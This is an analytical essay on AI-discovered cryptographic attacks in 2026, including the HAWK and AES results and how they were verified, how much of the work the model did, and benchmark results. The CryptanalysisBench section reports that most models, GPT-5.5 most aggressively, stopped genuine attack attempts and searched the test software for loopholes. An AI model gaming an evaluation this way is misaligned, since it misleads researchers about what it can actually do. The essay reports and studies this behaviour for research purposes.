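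The ratio that *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* singles out as the thing to watch is a poor guide to how much work checking takes in general. Anthropic says that the several hundred hours included learning the subject and preparing the paper, and someone who already knew the 2013 attack could have skipped much of that work. The ratio also compares the hours of a model that produced a billion tokens with the hours of two people. Comparing HAWK with AES is more informative, because people without specialist knowledge directed the work in both cases, and a program that recovers keys made one of the results far easier to check.

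Green argues more broadly that verification has become the bottleneck. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but much better at producing results that only look real, so human attention matters more than before. He makes an exception for attacks that run and for machine-checked proofs of well-understood theorems. Anthropic likewise predicts that researchers will struggle to validate results as fast as models produce them.

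AI also seems to be reducing the work that some checks take. Saarinen spent about 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing the June attack on HAWK by Ling and his co-authors. They had claimed that the number of attempts grows roughly as n³, or eightfold when n doubles. Saarinen measured the class number, a quantity from number theory that is related to the number of attempts. It rose about 360-fold between n = 8 and n = 16, from 242 to 87,330, which led him to the faulty assumption.

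In early August, Daniel Simon published a claimed fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely connected to lattice cryptography. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reports that Apon publicly questioned one of Simon's lemmas on 9 August. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry soon refuted the claim and published Lean code with their refutation.

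Both of these quick checks found errors, which is usually easier than showing that there are none. One false step was enough to invalidate the June attack. Nasr and Carlini had to examine every step of the AES attack before they could trust it, and most new attacks that turn out to be correct will need the same full check.

### Proposals for judging AI-generated attacks

Within hours of Weis's post, people on the pqc-forum were discussing how to handle more such claims. Saarinen argued there that AI-assisted cryptanalysis should come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets. He also predicts that conferences will start to require machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a paper's main contribution. His own records in the McEliece challenges, a public contest in code-based cryptography, meet his standard because he published the secret keys, which anyone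 can verify with the organisers' scripts.

The HAWK attack also meets the standard, and the AES attack partly does. The AES researchers still needed a month, because they had to design the demonstrations and work out what each one showed. Saarinen's rule shifts the work of checking from readers to the people making the claim, which is sensible if models make claims easy to produce.

Demonstrations on small targets can still mislead. In Saarinen's tests of the June attack, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded at n = 8, and someone who tested only that size might have thought the method promising. None of 51 trials succeeded at n = 16, but even at the earlier rate he would have expected fewer than one success, so this result alone proved little. The class number at two sizes exposed the problem. A useful rule would therefore require tests at several sizes and a measurement of how the amount of computation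 grows, as Straznickas and Weis provided for HAWK.

Apon asked for common rules for judging AI-generated claims. According to Qtonic Quantum, he warned that without them the field would face more claims than people could agree on, and that nobody has the resources to run their own verifier on every one. His model was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. Such a list could help reviewers decide what to read first, but some of its signs are no longer useful. The first sign on the list is that the authors do not use TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics, but any current model can write a tidy paper in TeX. Signs about content, such as a conflict with a known impossibility result, should stay useful for longer.

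Nasr and Carlini would go further and formalise the attack techniques themselves, so that a computer could check an attack without running it. They think this would have let them produce their paper about ten times faster. Formalisation would require cryptographers to agree on formal definitions of cost and to state assumptions they now leave to convention, such as that wrong keys behave randomly. Reviewers could then concentrate on what is new in each attack. But the work is at an early stage even for ordinary security proofs. Saarinen notes that the standard methods for these proofs are still being developed in Lean.

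The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs the field's main conferences, hosts a forum discussion titled "IACR in the Age of AI". An applied cryptographer who pointed Green's readers to it expects models to flood conferences with polished papers that combine existing protocols and prove the combination secure. He would like machine-checkable proofs to become the default but expects academia to move slowly, and he does not want to hand reviewing over to models entirely.

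## Autonomy: how much of the work was the model's

Anyone with a large server can check that the HAWK attack works, but only Anthropic knows first-hand how Mythos found it. Mythos was not on general release, so outsiders could not repeat the search and have to rely on the company's announcement, its two papers and one rewritten transcript. These sources describe the model's share in different terms. In the announcement, Anthropic says that Mythos achieved the two results "mostly autonomously", but it uses "semi-autonomously" for HAWK and "almost entirely autonomously" for AES. Nasr and Carlini write "completely autonomously", while Straznickas and Weis say only that most of the mathematical discoveries in their paper "were AI-assisted". In a forum post quoted by Qtonic Quantum, Weis credited the work to Mythos "with minimal technical guidance from people". Leiden University wrote that Claude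 "helped discover" the attack.

These descriptions conflict less when the jobs in a research project are considered separately. Those jobs are choosing a target, coming up with ideas, testing them, continuing when they fail, judging whether the result is right, and writing it up.

| Job | HAWK | AES |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | apparently people | people, against the model's advice |
| Supplying ideas | Mythos, from published work | Mythos, from published work |
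| Persisting | Mythos: one agent revived an idea that another had rejected | people, through short messages; then Mythos, for days at a time |
| Testing | Mythos wrote the program that checks the attack | people designed the final experiments and a model ran them |
| Judging the result | the operator and authors, then HAWK's designers | Nasr and Carlini, with comments from six specialists |
| Writing up | people and AI | mainly people |

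### HAWK: sixty hours with a non-specialist

Mythos and one Anthropic researcher did the 60 hours of work on HAWK within a single week. The researcher's background was in theoretical computer science, not lattices.

Mythos ran in a harness similar to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Several copies of the model worked as agents in a closed environment and could message each other. The agents had Python, the mathematics software Sage and published cryptography papers. They surveyed the literature, worked on the mathematics, ran experiments and wrote a program to check the finished attack. Anthropic says the researcher mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas or which software libraries to use for checking.

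Mythos corrected its own mistake about the key idea, but only because people had set up a harness in which its agents worked in groups. One agent dismissed the idea, a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until both agreed that the attack worked. With a single agent, the project might have ended at the first rejection, because the researcher knew too little about lattices to have much basis for overruling it.

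Advice can shape a project even if it contains no mathematics. Anthropic does not explain why its staff chose HAWK, a scheme for which van Gent and Pulles had already described most of an attack, or how the agents came to read the right papers. Picking van Gent and Pulles's paper out of a large library would have been the model's own achievement, but a short reading list that included it would have been a strong hint. "Semi-autonomously" is a fair word for what Anthropic describes, but the announcement includes none of the researcher's messages on HAWK, so readers cannot judge how much direction Mythos received.

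### AES: five short messages

For AES, a researcher built software that let Mythos propose and test hypotheses, then asked Mythos to improve on the best known attack. Mythos gave up in the first runs. In one, it reported that five and six rounds of AES-128 were "just genuinely hard" and that a different outcome would need a different target. In another, it said it had found nothing on five, six or seven rounds because "there's nothing easy to find".

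Anthropic published the messages that the researcher sent in response, with their spelling and grammar uncorrected. The table gives an extract from each.

| Situation | Message | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The first runs had given up | "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" | Mythos rewrote its own harness to look for new ideas, and found some for six rounds |
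| Mythos was working on six rounds | "why not do aes-128 r7?" | The search moved to seven rounds |
| A few hours later, Mythos was still trying simple attacks | "we want to find new attacks" | The search continued |
| The next morning, Mythos proposed another cipher | "no we don't want to change the targets" | Mythos stayed with AES |
| That night | "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" | Mythos found the Möbius Bridge within days |

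The five messages come to about 90 words as published. They mention no paper, technique or equation. Their only technical content is "r7". That choice was important because it pointed Mythos at a record that had stood since 2013. Mythos produced several hundred million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in three days of this work, and the total reached a billion after a few more days of refinement.

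The first message seems to have changed the most, when Mythos turned a person's complaint that the models weren't trying into a detailed research programme. Anthropic's published transcript of the run that found the Möbius Bridge shows one such programme. The agent's task, as an "inventor", was to find an entirely new family of attacks on six-round AES, as original as differential cryptanalysis had been in 1990. The brief ruled out five known families and listed nine suggested directions. The agent had 30 processor cores, 24 hours, working code for the cipher, a table of the best published attacks and the notes of earlier agents. Those agents had tried about 200 variants of known methods on six rounds, and none had beaten the record on data, time or memory.

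The brief contains the expertise that the researcher's messages lack, so it matters who wrote it. Mythos probably wrote much of it, since Anthropic credits the model with rewriting the harness, but it is not clear from the announcement which parts people wrote. The table of published attacks included a remark that any seven-round attack faster than 2^99 would be notable. That remark would count as guidance if a person wrote it.

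Probably no one steered the agent towards the answer. The brief asked for an attack on six rounds and ruled out meet-in-the-middle methods as the main approach, yet the agent's idea improved a meet-in-the-middle attack on seven rounds. The brief did make one suggestion that resembles the result, which was to study groups of transformations where the order of applying them matters, and to look for what stays together when they act on the cipher's internal data. The scalings and shifts that the Möbius Bridge ignores form such a group. The suggestion was far too general to give the idea away, but it may have helped.

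Mythos wrongly called an improvement impossible, but its agents could be strict about details. One of them found that an earlier brief had listed the complexity of a seven-round attack as 2^69, when the true figure was about 2^120. The setup encouraged this strictness by limiting each agent to 16 checks of a guessed key, which prevented it from searching by trial and error, and by requiring it to name any published attack better than its own.

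The transcript is better evidence of what the agent did than of how it reasoned. Mythos rewrote it, and Anthropic says this version keeps every action but summarises the programs and their output. A model that knows how the search ended may make it look more deliberate than it was. Anthropic also picked this run because it succeeded.

### A tool or a researcher

Green found the account "kind of hilarious". He wrote on Cryptography Engineering that Anthropic's staff had apparently told Mythos to get results and then "strapped its nose to the grindstone". He noted that Anthropic had not assembled a large team of specialists to tune the model, and concluded that models can now combine known results into new attacks without detailed human intervention. The programmer Simon Willison also enjoyed the messages, including their spelling mistakes, and called them the best part of Anthropic's article.

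The messages support Green's conclusion for AES, but he also applies it to HAWK, for which he had only Anthropic's description. He does not mention the work that went into the software, which is easy to forget when reading five short messages.

Denis draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. In *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, he points out that Mythos did not decide to study AES or to publish anything. He considers Nasr and Carlini the researchers responsible for the work and says the model "was a tool they used". He thinks such a tool is useful when experienced people choose the problem, give the model room to explore, and check every important claim.

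Anthropic stresses that the two researchers are not experts in cryptography, while Denis stresses their long records in security research. Both are right. It takes research experience, but not much knowledge of block ciphers, to recognise that a model has given up too early or to design tests for an attack that nobody can run. The AES project therefore shows what Mythos could do for skilled researchers outside their own field, but gives little evidence of what it would have done for a beginner.

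Denis is right about responsibility, but "tool" understates the model's part in the discovery. Nasr and Carlini say that a language model developed the Möbius Bridge, the optimizations and the arguments for correctness. They add that having people mainly verify a model's output "feels uncomfortable", which isn't how people usually feel about using a tool.

Saarinen complains that OpenAI and Anthropic make research sound like the work of single prompts, and he parodies one: "Solve this Conjecture. Don't even think of giving up!" The AES messages are close to this in tone. His own work on the June attack took far more prompting, but he was using commercial models, which may have needed closer direction than Mythos. He also wanted them to carry out one particular algorithm correctly, while the AES researcher could accept any improvement and so had less to specify.

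Anthropic's full account describes failed runs, a week of searching and several hundred hours of human work, rather than a single prompt. Saarinen's complaint applies more to how such stories spread than to the announcement itself, because the five messages are easier to repeat than the rest of the account.

### What the record leaves out

The roughly $100,000 that Anthropic reports for each result covers only model use, at the prices customers pay. For AES, that is about $100 per million tokens of output, including the cost of everything the agents read. The $100,000 does not cover building the software, the several hundred hours researchers spent on the AES attack and paper, or the time contributed by HAWK's designers and the six AES specialists. If the researchers spent 400 hours at $150 an hour, that would add $60,000. Anthropic does not say whether the AES figure includes the first runs,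 in which the agents gave up.

The larger gap is that Anthropic has not listed the targets on which Mythos found nothing, although the transcript shows many failed attempts within the AES project. Anthropic does describe some weaker results. Mythos found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another block cipher, and improvements of less than tenfold on attacks against the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. The announcement calls the HAWK and AES attacks the strongest found so far, so they are not typical. If only one project in five produced a result of this quality, each success would cost $500,000 in model use. That would change what a laboratory could expect from starting another project, but not how autonomous Mythos was in the projects that succeeded.

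Mythos's wish to change targets also looks more sensible given the later work. Serpent and LEA have had less scrutiny than AES, and the attacks on their reduced versions can be run in practice. The researcher who insisted on AES was looking for "something that worth publishing" and judged that other people would value a faster attack on the world's most studied cipher.

People also decide which results the public sees. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported on papers Anthropic published in November. The company had used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum encryption standards. A week later, Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described a joint statement by the two companies about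 weaknesses their unreleased models had found. A company has good reasons to hold back an attack until the people affected have had time to respond. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding results for safety or publishing only its most impressive work, and it may be doing both.

### The marketing objection

Dan Goodin, who covered the announcement for Ars Technica, warned that it is hard to know how much of Anthropic's reporting is "marketing hype". He still thought the findings deserved attention because they could signal important advances in breaking the cryptography people depend on.

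His warning applies much more to the account of how the attacks were found than to the attacks themselves. Anthropic released the program for the HAWK attack, and HAWK's designers had reviewed the work, so someone would have noticed any large exaggeration. No comparable check exists for the claim that people gave the model only nontechnical direction. That claim is also commercially valuable, because customers will pay more for a model that works without an expert.

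Anthropic published details that a purely promotional account might have left out, including the early refusals and the misspelt messages. These are weaker evidence of candour than they seem, because the model looks more capable the less people appear to have contributed, so even the unflattering details help promote it. Statements that reduce the model's share of the work are better evidence, such as "semi-autonomously" in the announcement and "AI-assisted" in the HAWK paper. The overall account is plausible, but its strongest wording, "completely autonomously", is true only of the mathematical ideas in the AES attack.

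Anthropic would settle much of the doubt if it released the original transcripts, every message its staff sent on both projects, and a list of the targets they tried. Independent researchers could also run a model in the same harness and see how often it finds an attack of similar quality. The training data of any model trained since July may include descriptions of these two attacks, so the researchers would have to use other targets.

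### Who should get the credit

Green listed "who should get credit for these new results" among his open questions. Both of Anthropic's papers name only people as authors, but Nasr and Carlini credit Mythos with the technical results in their acknowledgements. Straznickas and Weis describe their contribution as mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work".

An author usually gets credit for a paper's ideas and is responsible if the paper turns out to be wrong. Mythos had most of the new ideas here, but it cannot defend them at a conference or decide to retract them. Both papers name people as authors and state plainly what the model did, which keeps somebody responsible without hiding where the ideas came from. However, this means two people have their names on an attack that they say they did not devise.

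Earlier researchers also have a claim to credit. A person who builds on a paper usually remembers reading it and can cite it, but a model may draw on something from its training without being able to say where it came from. This could explain why Straznickas and Weis found attribution harder.

The question also affects researchers who don't use AI. The applied cryptographer who expects a flood of papers combining existing protocols thinks such papers deserve publication when they are useful, even if they are not very original. But he expects them to earn much less credit once a model can produce them in a few hours, even when people did all the work themselves.

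## AI as a research tool: what the results do and do not show

Two attacks are little evidence for judging a research tool, but within days several people drew general conclusions from them that are hard to reconcile with each other.

### Four early judgments

Anthropic wrote in its 28 July announcement that Claude can do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". It added that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

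Green was impressed too, but in his post the next day he wrote that this was not yet "super-intelligent cryptanalysis". He compared working with a model to wading in a pond whose floor drops off sharply. The model is a real help up to a certain point and useless just past it. He thought people doing advanced research could still find that point easily, but that it was slowly moving outwards.

Ling went further than either. In the forum post of 30 July that Saarinen reproduces, he announced "a historic moment in cryptology", in which AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis. He concluded from his own group's experience that people make mistakes and are slower than AI. He could imagine a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem people have designed.

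After HAWK's withdrawal, Ducas told Leiden University that he thought AI had completed a line of research that people had started. In his view, it had not learned the discipline of organising what mathematicians know.

Green and Ducas can both be right, since Green describes where a model stops helping and Ducas describes which part of the research it did. Only Anthropic and Ling conclude that AI has caught up with the best people. That conclusion requires that the results match expert work and aren't a few successes picked from many failures. The ability must also carry over to other targets. And experts must have been trying for the same results and lacked only time, because otherwise AI was first to results that hardly anyone else was pursuing.

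Some of Anthropic's own researchers were more careful on the day of the announcement. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) wrote in *CryptanalysisBench* that AI attacks "may soon match, and in places exceed, the published state of the art". The co-authors include Nasr and Carlini, who wrote the AES paper, and Dunkelman and Ronen, two of the six specialists who commented on that paper's draft.

### Whether the results match expert work

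Judged by their best results, the models do match experts. Specialists have published no attack on HAWK as strong as the one Mythos found, and the AES attack improved on a record that had stood for 13 years. But an expert's level also shows in how they do on problems that somebody else picked, and CryptanalysisBench tests models on 191 of those. (Schneier on Security presented the HAWK and AES attacks as products of this benchmark, but they came from separate projects.)

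Each task gives a model the source code of one cryptographic scheme and a formal game to win, such as recovering a secret key or forging a message. A separate program holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the game allows. The model has two hours to submit a script that wins by itself against fresh secrets. In games where a guess is right half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

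All but eight of the schemes come from four NIST competitions. People had already found practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. With four exceptions, the other 142 had no known practical attack, so Fluri and colleagues tested most of them at full strength and in three weakened versions. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of two runs.

| Schemes | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
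|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already broken by people | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Weakened: easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Weakened: medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Weakened: hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Not broken in practice, at full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Mythos 5 is a different model from the Mythos Preview that found the July attacks. Of the 49 broken schemes, Mythos 5 broke 42. Among older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 broke nine and Haiku 4.5 broke none, so Anthropic's description of rapid progress is fair.

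The high scores in the first row are weak evidence of expert ability because the attacks are published, and a model may have learned them in training. Fluri and colleagues read the models' transcripts and judged that about 78% of the successes exploited a flaw in the design rather than a bug in the code. However, they could not always tell whether a model had rediscovered an attack or reproduced it from training data.

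The last row is more informative, but it combines breaks with different causes. Together, the five models broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten of these breaks exploited programming errors in the reference code, and two exploited gaps in the specification that allow an insecure implementation. The other two schemes, SpoC and KINDI, had flawed designs.

SpoC is a cipher for small devices that encrypts and authenticates messages. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same attack, which recovers the full 128-bit key with two queries because the scheme mishandles empty messages. Earlier public attacks worked only on weakened versions or needed large amounts of data. KINDI is a method for agreeing on a secret key. Its designers left out a standard check to save time and offered a proof that the check was unnecessary. Mythos 5 found an attack that works because a lemma in that proof is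 false. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before. Both discoveries are real, but neither required deep mathematics, and KINDI's missing check is a well-known kind of mistake.

AIMer, a winner of South Korea's post-quantum competition, provides a better test of originality. In May 2026, Alex Biryukov, Pablo García Fernández and Aleksei Udovenko published a new attack on the function at its core. The models' training data reportedly ended in January 2026 or earlier, so it should not include this attack. The attack assumes that somebody misuses the scheme by running it on one secret with several public settings, and it becomes harder with fewer settings. The new attack works with as few as 11 settings, whereas a simple method needs about 109.

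Fluri and colleagues gave six models the same problem with 256, 150, 25, 15 and 11 settings. No model succeeded with 15 or 11, and none reinvented the human method with any number of settings. The failure with 11 is weak evidence, because the human attack then takes about 33 hours of computing. The comparison is fairer with 15, where the attack takes about an hour. Two models found a shortcut that the human authors had not used, which made the simple method work with about 24 settings. Oddly, both failed with 256, which should have been easier, so no single outcome here deserves much weight.

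On AIMer, the models improved a simple method but missed the deeper idea. That fits Green's pond and the July attacks, each of which linked known results in a new way. But two hours is little time for research, given that Mythos needed 60 hours for HAWK and about a week for AES.

To test the effect of more time, Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task. It then broke 47 of the 49 schemes that people had already broken, including SIKE, which it broke after 8.9 hours with the known attack by Castryck and Decru. Among the other 142, the number it could break in at least one version rose from 61 to 75. In about 49 of the 57 newly solved tasks, Mythos had already found the weakness in the shorter run, and it spent most of the extra time writing and running the attack. Longer runs of this kind therefore produce more finished attacks but few new ideas. It isn't clear why the week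 on AES went differently, though the persistent messages to try something new may have mattered more than the extra time.

The main results include no human baseline, and one would be hard to produce because few specialists would agree to attack 191 schemes for two hours each. The evidence supports the claim that AI has produced some results as good as an expert's, but not the broader claim that it works at an expert's level.

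### Failures as evidence

Anthropic has not said which targets Mythos tried in July without finding anything. The benchmark partly fills this gap, because Fluri and colleagues fixed the list of schemes before they ran the models. With a two-hour limit, Mythos 5 broke 12 schemes at full strength, but it exploited a design flaw in only two of them, SpoC and KINDI. With a sixteen-hour limit, it broke nine more, mostly through coding errors. Across both time limits, it failed on 386 tasks.

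These numbers don't give the failure rate of a human-style research project, because many of the schemes may have no practical attack. The models also broke some of the weakened versions because a script that reduced a scheme's parameters had accidentally damaged something else. Such accidents account for eight or nine of each model's successes.

How a model behaves when it is stuck affects its value for research, because a researcher can learn something from an honest report of a failed attack but almost nothing from a search for loopholes in the test software. On full-strength schemes, most of the models concluded that the cryptography was sound and spent their remaining time looking for such loopholes. GPT-5.5 did this most aggressively, with hundreds of scripted sessions per attempt. Opus 4.8 was the exception: it built its own copy of the scheme, checked the copy against the real one,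 tried a genuine attack and then reported that it had failed.

Outside cryptographers have since asked for records of such failures. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), urges AI laboratories to publish their unsuccessful attempts too, including which systems they failed to break and how hard they worked on each. CIRG formed to assess claimed breaks, and several of its members saw a set of new lattice results from Anthropic two weeks before their release in November.

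In November Anthropic said it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems that use unstructured lattices, which lack the extra symmetry of HAWK's ring. CIRG treated this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. A similar statement about the July work would not affect the validity of the HAWK attack, which works however many other projects failed. It would help a laboratory decide whether spending another $100,000 is likely to produce a result.

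### Other targets and other models

The ability carries over to other ciphers, but very unevenly. The best published attack on 13 rounds of LEA needed 2^98 pairs of inputs and 2^86 work, according to Anthropic, while Mythos's attack needs fewer than 2^30 inputs. On six rounds of Serpent, published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions, while Mythos found a practical attack. The gains on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 were much smaller. The gains on LEA and Serpent were far larger than those on AES, as one would expect if fewer people had studied those two ciphers.

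All of that comes from one company and one model. Saarinen's work is a better test of this premise, because he has no connection with Anthropic and used models anyone could buy, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Saarinen's first target was the attack on HAWK that Nelson and colleagues published in June under the title "a Guessing Game". He had the models extract pseudocode from the paper and list what an implementation would need. He then built the implementation in small steps, testing each one, and had models from different companies check each other's work.

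The resulting measurements led him to the faulty fourth assumption. The number of attempts the attack needs is related to the class number. He estimates, also heuristically, that the class number grows like n raised to a power proportional to n, which is faster than exponential.

Ling counted this among the cases where AI outpaced his group, but Saarinen gives the person a larger role. He says that nobody can reliably get advanced work out of a single prompt, and that "you drive the activities". The models contributed engineering by turning a difficult paper into working code within two days, and the code exposed a mistake that a reader might have taken much longer to find. This is an impressive use of AI as a tool, but it isn't evidence that the models can produce new ideas.

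The McEliece records come closer to that. McEliece is a family of encryption schemes based on error-correcting codes. In 2023 and 2024, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran a public contest to attack small versions of it, and labelled each challenge with the number of bits of work a brute-force search would take. When the contest closed, the highest label on any solved challenge was 83. In August, Saarinen reported secret keys for five challenges with labels from 129 to 252. By his count, they would have earned $50,000 in prizes two years earlier.

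The labels exaggerate the achievement because the brute-force figures they give are a poor guide to difficulty. The challenge labelled 252 was broken in six minutes and 15 seconds on a laptop, while the one labelled 129 took four and a half hours on a server. Saarinen also says his method is effective only for particular parameters. Other researchers had returned to these challenges since the contest, including Magali Bardet, Axel Lemoine and Jean-Pierre Tillich, who published an attack earlier in 2026.

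Still, the method is new. It extends another researcher's recently published key-recovery attack and replaces its search with linear algebra. Saarinen says he discovered the method through his AI experiments, though he doesn't separate the models' ideas from his own. Like the HAWK attack, it adds a missing piece to published work, but here a specialist was in charge.

A setup that checks the model's work seems to matter in all these cases. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) argues that language models stall on serious cryptanalysis without purpose-built support. In one failure it describes, the model produces a long paper proof against many rounds of a cipher but miscounts the unknowns, and human referees don't have time to check it. The paper advocates building such support, so stressing the limits of plain models helps its case. But Mythos also gave up on AES until it had rewritten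 its own harness. The ability that carries over to other targets is therefore the combined ability of the model, its tools and the person directing it.

### Whether experts lacked only time

Ling's lesson that people are slower than AI suggests that his colleagues would eventually have found the same results. That is plausible for HAWK, because people had described all but one step of the attack, and two of them published a weaker version two days after Anthropic's announcement.

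It is less convincing elsewhere. Specialists had 13 years to speed up the AES attack but little reason to do so while it required more data than anyone could obtain. SpoC's flaw takes only two queries to exploit, and anyone who asked what happens to an empty message could have found it, but the design had received too little attention. NIST's competitions leave behind dozens of losing designs, and a cryptographer gains little by breaking one. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* calls this "security by scarcity of human attention".

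On AIMer the positions were reversed. People found the deeper method and the models did not.

In July, the experts had mostly lacked a motive or had been looking at something else. "Beaten" is therefore too strong a word, because it implies that both sides were competing. The gaps in the experts' attention also suggest a way that laboratories can already use models. A model can examine every scheme in a competition, including those that no specialist will ever have a reason to read closely, and it doesn't have to be as good as the best expert to do so.

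### What happened after July

Events since the summer have tested the early judgments harder than expected. These events are of different kinds, and only some involve new ideas.

| Result | Date in 2026 | Mainly | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring of RSA-260 and RSA-896 | September | engineering | yes, by one multiplication |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November | new ideas | yes, with expert effort |
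| Quantum attack on structured lattices | November | new ideas | yes, but nobody can run it |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | disclosed in December | unknown | no |

The factoring records concern RSA, an older public-key system that anyone can break if they can split a large public number into its two prime factors. On 3 September, Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu had factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. On 19 September, Weis, a co-author of the HAWK paper, factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both prime factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

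*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the second record took ten days and about 30 years of processor time on graphics chips, and that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on those chips. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) considers RSA-2048, the size in common use, still out of reach of ordinary computers. Neither record involved a new algorithm. They matter as engineering because one person with an AI agent and a lot of idle hardware can now do work that used to need a specialised team.

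A reported result in mathematics is stronger evidence of what AI can do in research. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in partnership with Claude. Bernhard Riemann stated the problem in 1859, and generations of the best mathematicians had worked on it, so it had not stayed unsolved for lack of time, attention or motive.

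A second advance directly affects cryptography. CIRG mentions that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. It says this has led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers.

Anthropic's own lattice results followed on 30 November. Its unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including the type behind two of NIST's standards. In July Mythos had halved the dimension of HAWK's problem, which still takes exponential time to solve. The November algorithm takes time n^O(log n) for lattices of fixed rank, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat program Cryptocat, had an advance copy. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result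 is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it seemed to have been "entirely discovered by prompting Claude".

This is the strongest published evidence that AI can do more in cryptanalysis than supply a missing step, but the attack has no practical use yet. CIRG calls the amount of computation it needs "galactic". Even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to attack. CIRG also relied on AI models, the tool it is assessing, to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs.

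The last item in the table may be the most important, but it is also the one outsiders can say least about. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies are not publishing their methods.

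Two days earlier, Geller (2026) had reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who could explain the findings are staying quiet. The statement is good evidence that the ability extends to systems in use, since both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are hurrying to replace their own cryptography. It doesn't show whether the models had new ideas, searched thoroughly or did something else.

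### Whether anyone has changed their mind

None of the people who judged the July results appears to have publicly revised their judgment, though the evidence behind several of those judgments has changed.

Green wrote that the HAWK attack invented no fundamentally new mathematics. That is still true of the attack, but by November models could do more. He had allowed for this, writing that the limit of what models could do was moving and that he saw no sign of a ceiling.

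Ducas's view has held up less consistently. He thought the harder part of research was finding the right direction. A person chose the Riemann hypothesis as a target, but nobody had worked out a proof that was missing only one step, so his account of HAWK does not extend to this case. His other point, about organising knowledge, is harder to test against new theorems. Anthropic's November collection offers a little evidence against it, since CIRG says some of the findings strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography on unstructured lattices, which is closer to maintaining the field's knowledge than to attacking a scheme.

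Ling's worst case has not happened. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Saarinen showed Ling's post to a workshop in August and compared it to the reaction of professional code reviewers a year earlier, in mid-2025. He had been struck then that respected security specialists admitted models were better than them at finding vulnerabilities. He thought the July results meant that a change that had already happened in software had now reached cryptography.

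Anthropic's claim about top experts went beyond the evidence it had at the time. Two strong results and a promising list of smaller ones showed that a model could sometimes do what an expert does. By December the claim was easy to defend for mathematics, and the lattice algorithm had made it considerably more plausible for cryptanalysis.

Cryptographers have used cautious language. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) cites the HAWK and AES attacks as proof only that AI "can contribute to discovering weaknesses in cryptographic designs". Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) describes AI as a powerful new instrument for testing and strengthening cryptography, to be used "along with deep human expertise". Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She wrote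 this on 4 December, after the lattice results and the US government's public warning about deployed systems.

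## Which kinds of cryptography experts expect AI to weaken

Within a day of the July announcement, Green predicted that AI would find the next weaknesses in public-key cryptography, while Anthropic and the consultant Marin Ivezic expected them in ciphers that few people have studied. Public-key cryptography covers signatures such as HAWK and the methods two strangers use to agree on a secret key.

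### Green's contrast

A symmetric cipher such as AES, in which sender and receiver share one key, only has to scramble data in a way that the key can reverse. Designers can therefore layer fast operations that don't combine into anything simple. Green concluded that many more hours of intelligent work probably wouldn't do much to break such a cipher. An AI might eventually succeed with entirely new techniques, but Green had not seen a model show the intuition this would take. He also hoped that an AI able to do it could help people design stronger ciphers.

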